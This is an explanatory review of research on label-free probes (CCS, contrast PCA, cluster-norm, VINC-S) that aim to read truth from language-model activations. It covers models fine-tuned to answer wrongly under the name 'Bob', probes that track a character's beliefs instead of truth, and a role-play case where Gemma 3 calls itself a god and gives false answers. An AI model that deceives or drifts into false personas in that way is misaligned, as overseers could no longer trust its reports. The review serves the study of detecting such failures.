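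Farquhar and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the probes may be detecting a repeated word rather than Alice's beliefs. If Alice thinks the review is positive, the text that ends in "positive" repeats the word used for her opinion, and the text that ends in "negative" doesn't. A probe that only detected this repetition would give the same answers as one that tracked her opinion. The prompts for BoolQ and DBpedia also state her opinion using the words of the answer, so results on those datasets can't rule out either explanation. Expressing the opinion in other words, such as "Alice loved it", would be a better test.

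If everyone copies Alice's answers, as the prompt describes, her opinion is also the most likely way for the text to continue. The probes could therefore be tracking the answer the model predicts, even if the model doesn't represent Alice as a person with beliefs.

Whichever explanation is right, the probes' outputs did not indicate the review's sentiment. The uncertainty about the explanation mainly affects the claim that label-free methods detect the beliefs of simulated characters.

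### Alice's implied opinion

In another experiment, the task was to choose the topic of a short DBpedia text from two options. The prompt began with three worked examples, in which Alice correctly identified an album and then twice gave the wrong topic for a company. The prompt described her as an anti-capitalist who always answers wrongly when the topic is a company. In the control version, she answered all three examples correctly. The text didn't include Alice's opinion on the final question, which rules out simple word matching.

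Half of the final texts were about companies, and the rest came from 13 other categories. The team used only those 13 categories to set the sign of each probe. Using all the texts might have reversed a probe that followed Alice, which would have hidden the effect.

On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers for companies. These probes were accurate on the other topics, so they had not simply failed. In *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a talk about the work, Varma (2024) said they had learned the feature corresponding to Alice instead of truth.

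Contrast PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answers for texts about companies. This is the clearest case in these experiments where a distraction that misled CCS had little effect on the two simpler methods. The plot of Chinchilla's activations still showed four clusters, divided by the right choice and by whether the text was about a company. Farquhar and colleagues take this to mean that the simpler methods are also at risk, even though their accuracy does not show it.

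The true answer here is open to dispute, because the text ends with the line 'Alice says "Choice 1"' rather than a plain claim about the topic. For a company text, that line is literally true if Choice 1 is the wrong topic, because that is what Alice would say. The probes that matched her answers may have correctly judged whether the line fits the story. On this reading, CCS found the true answer to a different question from the one the experimenters had in mind. Someone using the method would still have a problem, because the loss does not specify which question the probe should answer.

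Burns and colleagues kept the run with the lowest loss. This would solve the problem only if the probes that detect the right topic also have lower losses, and the theorems give no reason to expect that.

### The same tests on the T5 models

These are the results for the two smaller models, with the TruthfulQA test in the last row:

| Test | T5-11B | T5-FLAN-XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Banana and Shed | Similar to Chinchilla on IMDB and BoolQ, but less accurate; about chance on DBpedia | More resistant, but some CCS runs detect the added word |
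| Alice's stated opinion | One mention is enough for the methods to follow her | The methods mostly follow her after five mentions; CCS runs split |
| Alice's implied opinion | CCS scores about 60% on other topics and much higher on companies, in both versions of the prompt | High accuracy on all topics in both versions |
| Three prompts for TruthfulQA | Mostly chance | Less systematic differences; k-means does best with the professor prompt |

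T5-11B's results on the implied opinion have little to do with Alice, since they were about the same in the control version. The team thinks the probe had mostly learned to recognise companies. Such a probe does well when the right choice is "Company" but can't tell the other 13 topics apart.

Distractions affected the search less with T5-FLAN-XXL than with T5-11B in every test that T5-11B could do at all. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning is the reason. That fits the 2022 results, where extra training on question answering seemed to make right answers stand out more in UnifiedQA than in T5. But enough repetitions of Alice's opinion still misled the search with T5-FLAN-XXL, and in the implied-opinion test the texts also separated by whether they were about companies. The team thought the right choice was the more prominent of these two features largely by luck.

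On DBpedia with the added words, the label-free methods scored about 50 per cent on T5-11B, but the labelled probe solved the task. The team concluded that the information was present but not prominent enough for the label-free methods to find. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because they measured the labelled probe's accuracy on its own training data. That probe's input covers both texts in a pair, which for T5-11B means 2,048 numbers per question. If there were fewer questions than that, the probe could probably fit random labels too.

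Chinchilla differs from the T5 models in size, design and training, so these comparisons can't show whether distractions become a bigger problem as models grow.

### Ordinary prompts and ordinary data

The team also ran a test without planting anything. They used three prompts to ask whether answers to TruthfulQA questions, which exploit common misconceptions, were true or false. The default prompt contained only the question and the answer. The "literal" prompt began with an instruction to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. The "professor" prompt said that a Professor Smith had been given the same instruction.

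On Chinchilla, the default prompt gave poor accuracy, and the other two prompts did better, especially with contrast PCA and k-means. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method for detecting what a model knows should not depend on details of the prompt, and that there is no principled way to choose a prompt when nobody knows the right answers. The second point is strong, because picking the most accurate prompt requires labels.

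The first is more open to doubt. An instruction to avoid myths is relevant to a test about myths, and it may lead the model to compute whether an answer is literally true instead of whether people commonly give it. If so, the prompt changes which features the model computes, as well as which one the search prefers. Training on several prompt wordings at once may not solve this. When the team did so for the other datasets, as Burns and colleagues had done, it made little difference.

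Schouten and Bloem found a competing feature, sentiment, already present in the standard dataset COPA. A COPA prompt might say that a host served dinner to his guests and offer two possible effects, "His guests went hungry" and "His guests were gracious". The two options often differ in sentiment as well as plausibility. In Llama-2-7B, the top direction found by the covariance method described earlier tracked sentiment and was 53 per cent accurate on the actual task. The next direction reached 70 per cent, slightly more than the best of 30 CCS runs.

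That method ignores the variance terms that had caused contrast PCA to fail at the full stop, so high variance alone can't explain this failure. Like truth, sentiment took opposite values for the two options, but it did so more strongly. Measuring consistency better doesn't help when a competing feature is also consistent. In 2026 tests, Canavan and colleagues likewise found that most methods pick the most salient feature instead of the one specified in the prompt.

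Farquhar and colleagues also checked how often CCS and contrast PCA give the same answer. If two methods are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of questions. In every case the team tested, CCS and contrast PCA agreed more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent. The team took this as support for Scott Emmons's earlier argument that CCS's performance comes mostly from the contrast pairs and little from the consistency loss.

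Agreement above this baseline is only weak evidence that two methods have found the same feature, because almost any two methods will tend to make mistakes on the same hard questions. Fry and colleagues found that the directions themselves were quite different. A stronger result from the same experiments is that, with ordinary prompts, contrast PCA and k-means did as well as CCS or better across Chinchilla's layers, even though neither uses the consistency loss.

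### Consistent probes that detect negation

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reported an even simpler failure in LLaMA-30B, a decoder-only model with 33 billion parameters and 60 layers. They trained CCS on short factual statements paired with their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The loss was very low, but accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent. The lowest possible score was 50 per cent because the sign was chosen using labels.

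| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy (%) | Average output, plain statements | Average output, negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2 | 0.389 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8 | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2 | 0.968 | 0.035 |

A probe that ignores the text can't get a loss below 0.20, so these probes must have been using something in the text. The probes at layers 56 and 60 had learned to detect negation. They gave nearly every plain statement a probability close to 1 and nearly every negated one a probability close to 0, although only about half of each group was true. The probe at layer 52 was consistent in some other way that was no more closely related to truth.

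Levinstein and Herrmann centred the activations, which should have prevented this, and divided them by their standard deviation. One likely reason centring failed is that the probes in the table were not linear. They had a hidden layer of 100 units, so they could use differences between the two groups other than their averages. A linear probe must give both groups the same average score on centred training data, so it can't simply score one group higher than the other. However, the other methods they tried gave similar results, so the hidden layer may not be the whole explanation.

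Probes trained with labels also had trouble with negation. When trained on plain statements about other topics, they classified plain scientific facts with 81 to 83 per cent accuracy, but negated ones with only 37 to 41 per cent. Adding the plain versions of those facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53 and 60 per cent. Truth across both kinds of sentence was therefore hard to read at these late layers even with labels, so the CCS loss does not fully explain the failure.

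The failure also does not occur in every decoder-only model, since CCS trained on similar pairs in Llama-2-13B found a direction that affected the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark used a middle layer in that experiment, while Levinstein and Herrmann tested only three layers, all near the end of their model.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that no consistency test could isolate truth. For any statement x and any property P,

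Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x or not P) = 1

A probe could output the probability that "x is true and most people believe it" when given a statement x, and the probability that this is false when given the negation of x. The two probabilities would add up to 1. Requiring the probe to obey all the other laws of probability would rule out some properties other than truth, but far from all.

This is correct, but it requires the probe to treat the two texts differently. Suppose it instead tested whether each text is both true and widely believed. If x is true but not widely believed, x fails the test, and its negation fails because it is false. Both get a probability of 0, so the consistency loss is 1. CCS therefore penalises this mixture of truth and popularity if the training data include enough unpopular truths.

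The search can settle on what most people believe, because it does not penalise popularity itself. People who believe a statement usually reject its negation, so "most people believe this" gives nearly opposite answers for the two, whether or not most people are right. The same goes for one particular person's beliefs, as long as that person has an opinion on every question and doesn't contradict themselves.

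## Whether larger models hold more features that compete with truth

CCS can find what a person or group believes instead of what is true, so how well it works in larger models depends partly on how many such truth-like features those models compute. Burns expected a handful, while Farquhar and colleagues expected a great many. Later experiments partly support the worry about competing features, because a character's beliefs become easier to read from the activations as models grow. But when one team introduced a feature that competes with truth into models of several sizes, the team's probes recovered truth better in the more capable models. Most of those probes were trained with labels, unlike CCS, so the result is only weak evidence about CCS.

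### A handful of candidates or hundreds

Burns reasoned from what helps a model predict text. For an ordinary question, it may help to compute whether an answer is true and whether a person would call it true. It would rarely help to compute whether Bill Gates would call it true, unless the prompt asks about him. Burns's argument has four hypotheses:

- A superhuman model will consistently represent only a few truth-like features.
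- Something like CCS can list them all, for example by finding one feature and then searching for another that also has a low loss but gives unrelated answers.
- One feature on the list will be whether a text is actually true.
- Further tests that need no labels can pick out that feature.

He usually imagined that the last step would need one to three bits of information, enough to choose among two to eight candidates. He thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, probably wouldn't be very different. That seems optimistic, because ten yes-or-no tests can single out one candidate in 1,024 only if someone can devise tests that each halve the remaining candidates and knows in advance which result to expect from truth on each one.

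Burns proposed a test for the simplest case, in which the only two candidate features are what a human would say and the model's own estimate of the truth. On questions too hard for any human, the human feature should give a probability near 0.5, meaning "I don't know", while the model's feature should be confident. The confidence loss in CCS already favours the model's feature on such questions.

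The test is less useful if people are confident about things they can't know. For example, a feature that represents what believers in astrology would say might give very confident answers to questions that no human can answer.

Burns also considered a third candidate, what a misaligned AI system would say, which would be confident too. He offered only a rough sketch of a test, which looks at the questions where this feature and the model's own conclusions disagree. If the model has to keep track of the lies to simulate a liar, the activations behind the liar's answers should predict these disagreements better than the activations behind the honest answers.

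Farquhar and colleagues reject the hypothesis that only a few features will compete with truth. A model that predicts text from the internet would benefit from representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. Stricter consistency rules would not exclude these features. A majority vote among them would not reliably find the truth, because many groups can share the same mistake.

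The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of features. Burns meant features that a model computes for almost any text, and he allowed for others that appear when a prompt makes them relevant. A label-free search only uses activations from the prompts it is given, so it can't pick up a feature that is inactive on those prompts. But real prompts may mention people or imitate a group's style, and then features representing those people's beliefs may become active.

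Paul Christiano, replying to Burns, thought the number of features mattered less than how simply each can be decoded. He argued that if a linear probe can read truth, doing so is much simpler than computing answers designed to look true, and that stricter consistency checks could rule out most other competing features. On subjects that people don't understand, he was less sure that reporting the truth is simpler to decode than using the same knowledge to produce whatever answer training rewards. He still put the odds at better than even, at least for some time after models pass human level.

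The number of competing features matters if each has some chance of standing out more than truth. Suppose each independently has a 5 per cent chance. The chance that at least one stands out more than truth is then 14 per cent with three such features and 92 per cent with fifty. Larger models could also make truth stand out more, which would lower the chance for each feature, so answering the question requires experiments.

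### A planted rival at several sizes

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make mistakes that follow simple rules when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78. He says a city is in the northern hemisphere if it is in the eastern one. Since Bob has a definite answer to every question, his answers can satisfy the CCS loss as well as the true answers do.

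The team fine-tuned eight base models separately on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models. The base models were Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B, and Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. For each dataset, the team labeled the easiest quarter of the questions easy and the hardest quarter hard, using measures of difficulty such as the size of the smaller number in a sum.

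In the main test, the team fitted probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. This imitates a situation in which people can check a model's answers only on easy questions and the output is wrong on some of the others. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

All three values measure how well a probe separates right answers from wrong ones. The floor, which averaged 0.53, comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers from Bob's prompts. The ceiling, which averaged 0.87, comes from a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts. Both probes use the last layer. PGR is the share of the gap between floor and ceiling that a probe recovers, so a probe with a PGR of 0 does only as well as the one that predicts Bob's answers, which can be better or worse than guessing.

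These are the average scores for the four methods that use contrast pairs:

| Method | Labels used to find the direction | Fitted on Alice's easy questions | Fitted on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.75 | – |
| Difference in means | Yes | 0.72 | – |
| CCS | No | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Contrast PCA | No | 0.54 | 0.36 |

A PGR of 0.54 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71, so both label-free methods found something useful on Alice's easy questions. Both did much worse when they used every question, which should have been an advantage of not needing labels, and the AUROC for CCS fell to about 0.58. Mallen and colleagues conclude that these methods do not benefit directly from being unsupervised.

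Truth was still easy to read from the activations, since a probe trained with correct labels reached an AUROC of 0.862 on Bob's hard questions, compared with 0.867 on Alice's. The unsupervised search must therefore have found something else. Bob's answers are a likely candidate, at least on some datasets. On hard subtraction problems, CCS fitted on all the data had an AUROC of about 0.42, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it partly tracked Bob's answers. The search may also have picked up the names Alice and Bob, as it did the words "Banana" and "Shed" in experiments by Farquhar and colleagues.

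Prompt wording also mattered. Mallen and colleagues compared three sets of prompts on Mistral 7B: a single template, a mixture of at least ten templates in different styles, and a standardised mixture in which every prompt ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct. The table gives the PGR for each.

| Method | Fitted on | Single | Mixture | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
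| CCS | Everything | 0.23 | −0.05 | 0.39 |
| Contrast PCA | Alice's easy questions | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Contrast PCA | Everything | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.67 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.65 |

With the plain mixture, both label-free methods failed completely, while the labelled probe hardly changed. With the standardised prompts, contrast PCA did slightly better on all the questions than on the easy ones alone, and it beat the labelled probe. So a label-free method can sometimes find truth despite a planted competing feature, and a question that explicitly asks about facts may make truth stand out more. This comparison used only one model, so it can't show whether such prompts help more or less in larger models.

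### What happened as the models grew

PGR on Bob's hard questions increased with the capability of the base model. This counts against the worry that larger models contain more distractions, which should make recovery fall. However, the published trend averages over datasets and probing methods, and five of the seven methods use labels.

Such an average can hide a decline in the label-free methods. If the five labelled methods each gained 0.10 between two sizes and the two label-free methods each lost 0.20, the average of the seven would still rise slightly.

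The paper reports no separate size trend for CCS or contrast PCA, but it does give averages with and without Pythia 12B. Including that model lowers the score for CCS on everything from 0.16 to 0.15 and the score for contrast PCA on everything from 0.37 to 0.36. The largest model therefore did no better than the average of the others in this test, assuming both averages come from the same runs. Including Pythia 12B raises the score for CCS fitted on Alice's easy questions from 0.53 to 0.54. These differences are too small to establish a trend in either direction. The other models also include Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, which may be more capable than Pythia 12B despite being smaller.

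The experiment also held the number of planted rivals constant, since every model learned one Alice and one Bob. A larger model could therefore differ only in how strongly it represented the two, or in distractions that were there before fine-tuning. Farquhar and colleagues, however, worry about a model that has learned hundreds of points of view from ordinary text.

Before running the experiment, Mallen and colleagues considered three ways a model might represent what different characters know:

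- The activations might encode each character's answers only when that character is in the prompt. No probe could then read the truth from Bob's prompts.
- They might encode every character's answers in every prompt.
- They might always encode the truth, or the view of some typical character, and adjust it to suit whoever is in the prompt.

Probes trained on Alice's answers still predicted her answers on Bob's prompts, and probes trained on Bob's answers did not switch to Alice's when the name changed. The team took this as evidence that the models encode knowledge independently of the context. This helps probes read the truth when the output is false, but it also means that a feature that competes with truth can remain in the activations when nothing in the prompt calls for it.

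A model can't represent the knowledge of every character it has read about. Mallen and colleagues consider it implausible that a base model has a feature for Jennifer Aniston's knowledge in most contexts, because the activations have limited room. They suggest measuring this "persona capacity" by varying how many characters a model learns and how often each appears. Repeating that at several model sizes, with separate scores for CCS and contrast PCA, would test Burns's disagreement with Farquhar and colleagues much more directly. Wider models have more room, so they should have a higher capacity, but the 2023 experiment did not measure it.

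The label-free methods had one advantage over labelled probes. When they did well on Alice's easy questions, they usually did well on Bob's hard ones too, and they rarely agreed with the model's output when it repeated Bob's mistakes. Labelled probes could do well on Alice's questions and still match the model's wrong answers on Bob's, especially in later layers. A poor CCS score on easy questions is therefore a useful warning, provided that labels exist for those questions.

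### Reading other people's beliefs

Several experiments have tested whether activations encode what a character in a story believes. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) found that linear probes could read different agents' beliefs from the activations, and that changing the activations greatly changed the models' behaviour. They did not compare models of different sizes.

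Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) made that comparison with 12 Pythia and Llama-2 models in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*. In one of their stories, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, with or without Noor noticing. The prompt ends with a statement about what Noor believes. The team trained one set of probes to judge the statement from Noor's perspective and another to judge it from the perspective of an all-knowing observer.

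Probes could easily decode the observer's view at every model size, with 95 per cent accuracy even on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The information appeared in the first layers, so the probes may have relied partly on surface wording.

Noor's view was harder for the probes to decode, but their accuracy increased with model size. The best probes reached about 60 per cent on Pythia 12B and about 80 per cent on Llama-2 13B. These two models are nearly the same size, so size alone can't explain the gap. The team attributes it to Llama-2's training data, which contained almost seven times as many tokens as Pythia's.

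Further training also raised accuracy, by up to 29 points for the chat version of Llama-2 7B and up to 26 for an instruction-tuned Pythia 6.9B, but only marginally for Llama-2 70B. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels stayed at chance, so the larger Llama-2 models do not score higher just because they have more activation values to fit.

This is the clearest evidence that larger models have more truth-like features that a linear probe can detect. In a small Pythia model, a probe can find what is actually in the pitcher but hardly anything about what Noor believes, while in a large Llama-2 model it can find both. It is less clear whether Noor's belief stands out enough to mislead a search without labels. Bortoletto and colleagues recovered most of the probe's accuracy from a limited number of principal components, so at least part of the belief signal lies in the higher-variance directions.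 They did not test whether that signal had higher variance than truth, or whether CCS would choose it.

Adding ten random tokens before the statement, or an irrelevant belief from another story, also made Noor's view harder to decode, while accuracy for the observer's view stayed at about 95 per cent or higher. If the truth signal is more robust than the signals for characters' beliefs, that may help a label-free search find truth across varied prompts. But CCS failed on Mallen and colleagues' mixed templates, so this advantage is not always enough.

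Tests of model output show a similar trend with size. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested the Pythia and Olmo2 families on the false-belief task, which asks where a character will look for an object that someone has moved without the character's knowledge. Models scored above chance only if they were large enough and had enough training, and the ability appeared relatively late in pretraining. Post-training helped most in the hardest condition, where the character's belief was false and the text did not state that belief.

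Even then, the models did not fully separate what different characters knew. When Rivière and colleagues asked Olmo2 13B about the character who had moved the object, and so always knew where it was, the answers still depended on what the other character knew and on whether the question used a verb such as "thinks", which does not imply that the belief is true. This could be a problem for a label-free search even if a model has few truth-like features, because a direction that mixes two characters' knowledge could be consistent without matching what either character knows.

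### False claims and irrelevant words

A competing feature can also come from text in the prompt that has no connection with anyone's beliefs. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) put a sentence or word before a factual question and measured, in models of different sizes, how much it raised the logit of a wrong answer taken from that text. A logit is the number a model computes for each possible next token before converting it to a probability. Raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its probability by about 2.7 relative to a token whose logit stays the same.

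The team tested seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters and repeated the experiment on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion. In both families, the effect E followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

E(N) = a × N^b

A negative b means that larger models are less affected. For the question about the capital of Germany, converting b to a change per doubling in size gives:

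| Text before the question | Wrong answer | Cerebras-GPT | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | Munich | −20% | −16% |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." | Paris | −9% | −6% |
| "The water is warm." | warm | +7% | +6% |
| "Calculator." | Calculator | +16% | +12% |

Between the smallest and largest Cerebras-GPT models, the effect of a false claim fell from 9.69 to 2.30, while the effect of a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying patterns from the prompt and at suppressing claims that conflict with stored knowledge. A random word makes no claim for the model to suppress, so better copying increases its effect.

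If the same happened in the activations that CCS uses, a larger model would be easier to distract with "Banana" and "Shed" but harder to distract with a false statement. The experiment did not test this, because it measured whether a model tends to repeat a word, not how much the activations vary. Alice's stated opinion also differs from the claim about Munich because it is a true report of what she thinks, so stored knowledge would not lead a model to suppress it. Still, the opposite trends are a reason not to assume that all distractions grow or shrink together.

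### When one direction changes meaning

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, found that models use a shared slot for what a character believes and what is real, whereas the debate so far has treated each character's beliefs as a separate feature. They gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red" and asked either what Anna thought or what colour the cup was. They then copied small parts of the activations from one prompt to another to see which ones changed the answer.

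One part, which Steele and colleagues call the slot, carried the colour. Replacing it changed answers about reality almost as much as answers about Anna's belief, so the model was not storing beliefs separately. Another part, the router, sits at the point where the question is asked and determined whether the model answered with the belief or with reality. Steele and colleagues found the same arrangement in Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 models.

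On this account, a model might not need a new feature for each new character, which favours Burns's expectation of a small number of features. But if a truth probe detects whether a statement fits whichever perspective the router has selected, the same direction could track reality in one prompt and a character's belief in another. This is only a possibility, because Steele and colleagues studied colours rather than judgements of true and false.

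Steele and colleagues traced the mechanism only in models with at least 7 billion parameters, because smaller ones did not perform the task reliably. In a test of whether a model could infer a character's belief from what the character had seen, three 7B models succeeded and three 3B models did not. Qwen2.5-3B was right 87 per cent of the time, but its accuracy varied by 28 points depending on which event came last, so it may often have repeated the most recent colour. Steele and colleagues also cite a 2026 comparison of 41 open models by Trott and others, in which larger models were more sensitive to what characters know.

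In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested how earlier sentences affect truth probes. They put relevant or irrelevant statements before an answer to a school science question and measured how much the probe's probability changed. Their label-free probe was a variant of CCS that looks for a direction along which the two texts in each pair are mirror images.

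When the probes were trained on Llama-2 7B with questions that had no preceding statements, an unrelated statement changed the label-free probe's probability 1.22 times as much, on average, as a relevant one did. For a labelled probe, the ratio was 0.90, so labels did not solve the problem. Training on questions with relevant statements reduced the ratios to 0.67 and 0.58. Errors of this kind were not consistently lower in Llama-2 13B. A comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence about a trend, but it gives no sign that a larger model fixes the problem.

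Long conversations can have a bigger effect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used labels to train probes on basic factual questions, then applied them to Gemma 3 models during role-play. One conversation gradually led the model to describe the spiritual power of chakras and to call itself a god. By the end, the probe for the 27B model scored false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones, and the model's accuracy on these questions had fallen from 78 per cent to zero. On general factual questions, its accuracy was still 95 per cent, and the probe still gave true answers higher scores.

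Lampinen and colleagues tried to make the probe robust by training it partly on prompts that told the model to give the opposite of every real answer, so the probe could not simply track which answer the model was about to give. Still, in one conversation where two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious, the probe's scores switched back and forth with the speaker. A science-fiction story had much less effect, even when it was about a conscious language model. The researchers therefore think the changes come from the role the model is playing, rather than from a lasting change in what it knows.

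CCS did no better. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that were at least 90 per cent accurate on general questions asked without a conversation. After a long conversation, these probes often scored at or below chance on questions about its topic, and often below chance even on the general questions. A probe's sign could therefore be correct at the start of a conversation and wrong by the end, even though the probe had not changed.

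The effect was strong in the 27B model, somewhat weaker in the 12B model and small in the 4B model. Kukreja and colleagues found the reverse trend for false claims, but they gave base models single false sentences, which conflict with what the models have learned. The long conversations here instead gave instruction-tuned models a role to continue. Lampinen and colleagues also note that the effect may be small in the 4B model because it processes long contexts less well. They compared sizes only with labelled probes, so how the effect on CCS changes with size is unknown.

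If the trend holds, Burns's plan to list a model's truth-like features could fail even if the list contains only one direction. That direction could be correctly identified as truth on ordinary questions and still give wrong answers once the model takes on a role.

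## Attempts to steer the search back to truth

A competing feature can fit the CCS loss as well as truth does, so several teams have changed either the activations used in the search or the property being searched for. Most of these changes help with the kind of competing feature the team was trying to address. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested a range of methods on less convenient data, and no method performed well on all of it.

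### Normalising each cluster separately

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) introduced a method meant to remove distractions from the activations before the search begins. CCS normally subtracts one average from all the "Yes" texts and another from all the "No" texts. Cluster-norm first sorts the questions into clusters, then does the same subtraction within each cluster and divides by the standard deviation within the cluster.

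The method forms the clusters by averaging the two activations in each contrast pair and grouping questions whose averages are close together. Truth should take opposite values in the two texts and so cancel out of the average, but a word that appears in both texts, such as "Banana", remains and can determine the clusters.

In the "Banana" and "Shed" experiment, CCS had picked up the product of the added word and the answer, which ordinary centring does not remove. Within the "Banana" cluster, this product is 1 for every "positive" text and −1 for every "negative" one, so subtracting the cluster's average for each answer leaves 0 for every text. The truth signal remains if each answer is right about half the time within the cluster.

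That condition can fail because both texts in a pair contain the same movie review, so their average may encode the review's sentiment. If the clusters divided along sentiment, "positive" would always be right in one cluster and always wrong in the other, and the subtraction would remove information about truth as well. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs the average to contain no information related to knowledge, which they say seems to hold in practice but may need more investigation. Very small clusters can also be unbalanced by chance. The team allowed clusters of five questions, and in a balanced dataset all five would have the same right answer about 6 per cent of the time.

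The main tests used Mistral-7B, with activations from three quarters of the way through the model. The team trained 50 probes in each setting and tested them on data with ordinary centring, since a useful probe has to work on texts outside the training clusters. The last three rows of the table use CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false statements, with plain, literal and professor prompts like those of Farquhar and colleagues. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

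| Test | CCS | CCS with cluster-norm | Contrast PCA | Contrast PCA with cluster-norm | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| Plain prompt | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 | 81 |
| Literal prompt | 73 | 74 | 79 | 79 | 81 |
| Professor prompt | 76 | 76 | 79 | 79 | 81 |

With random words, cluster-norm raised the share of the ceiling recovered by CCS from 7 to 61 per cent, and by contrast PCA from 2 to 70 per cent. With Alice's opinion, only CCS improved much. Cluster-norm made no real difference to the gap between prompts. Laurito and colleagues had expected this because those prompts contain no distraction to remove. They also state that cluster-norm does not separate what a model knows from what a simulated character would know.

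The team repeated the first two tests on Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, Phi-2 and Phi-3. Cluster-norm usually helped in the random-word test, and it helped less in the opinion test. Phi-2 was an exception, with cluster-norm making its probes less accurate in the opinion test. The team tentatively suggested that this was because Phi-2 is less capable in general, but that is doubtful, since its zero-shot accuracy on the unmodified reviews was 84 per cent with one prompt and 54 with another, compared with 51 and 50 for Pythia-6.9B. These five models and the original one all have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how well cluster-norm works in much larger models.

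Laurito and colleagues also tried to repeat the experiment in which Alice only implies her wrong answers about companies, but could not reproduce the effect. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes chose the right topic even without cluster-norm, and none followed Alice. The model's output did follow her, and its zero-shot accuracy on company texts fell from 96 to 39 per cent. CCS therefore recovered right answers while the output was wrong, as its inventors had hoped it would.

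The team thinks size is the most likely reason for the different result, because the original experiment used Chinchilla, which is ten times larger. If so, Alice's opinion stands out in the large model but not in the small one, which is the pattern Farquhar and colleagues worried about. This is weak evidence because the two models also differ in their training, but few other comparisons address so directly whether CCS is more likely to find a distracting feature instead of truth in larger models.

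In a later test, Canavan and colleagues applied cluster-norm to maths problems in which a professor endorses one of two solutions. The method did not appreciably improve either CCS or contrast PCA on Llama 3.1 8B. This may be because the prompts don't form useful clusters, since the professor gives a different number for each problem, whereas "Banana" and "Shed" divide a dataset into two obvious groups.

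### Requiring paraphrases to agree

In 2023, EleutherAI tried adding requirements to the search instead of removing distractions. Its method, VINC-S, is named for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. The variance and negative covariance terms come from contrast PCA. The invariance term favors directions that score different wordings of the same statement similarly, because rewording should not change whether the statement is true.

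The method needs several paraphrases of each text, and it looks for the direction w, with length 1, that maximises

αV + γC − βP + σL

V measures how much the scores vary between questions, and C measures how strongly the scores of the two opposite answers move in opposite directions. Both use scores averaged over each question's paraphrases. P is the variance of the scores among paraphrases of the same text. L, which is optional and needs labels, grows with the squared distance between the average true text and the average false text along the direction. The experimenter chooses the four weights α, β, γ and σ.

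Each term has the form wᵀMw for some matrix M, so the whole formula becomes wᵀAw for a single matrix A. The best direction is the eigenvector of A with the largest eigenvalue (an eigenvector is a direction that A stretches or flips but does not turn). A computer can find it exactly, without the random starting points that make CCS vary from run to run. With the labelled term alone, the best direction is the mass-mean direction that Marks and Tegmark used.

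The paraphrase term should penalise a feature such as formality. If a formal wording scores 1 and an informal one −1, the variance within the question is 1, while a perfect truth feature would have a variance of 0. But the term would barely penalise a feature that tracks someone's beliefs, because a person who believes a statement will usually believe its paraphrases too.

EleutherAI tested VINC-S on the models that answer wrongly for Bob, fitting probes on Alice's easy questions and applying them to Bob's hard ones. With standardised prompts and an average over all layers, the best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for the mass-mean direction and 0.611 for contrast PCA. These gains are small, and picking the best of many settings on the same benchmark slightly inflates them. The team called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful".

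The best settings all gave weight to variance and none to negation consistency. Variance helped, although the team had suspected it would not be useful because it has no principled connection with truth. Averaged over all layers, the consistency term made results worse. Labels helped no more than variance did. Schouten and Bloem later found the opposite at the full stop in Llama-2-7B, where dropping the variance terms made the search succeed. The right balance between the terms seems to depend on the model and the data, and finding it requires labels.

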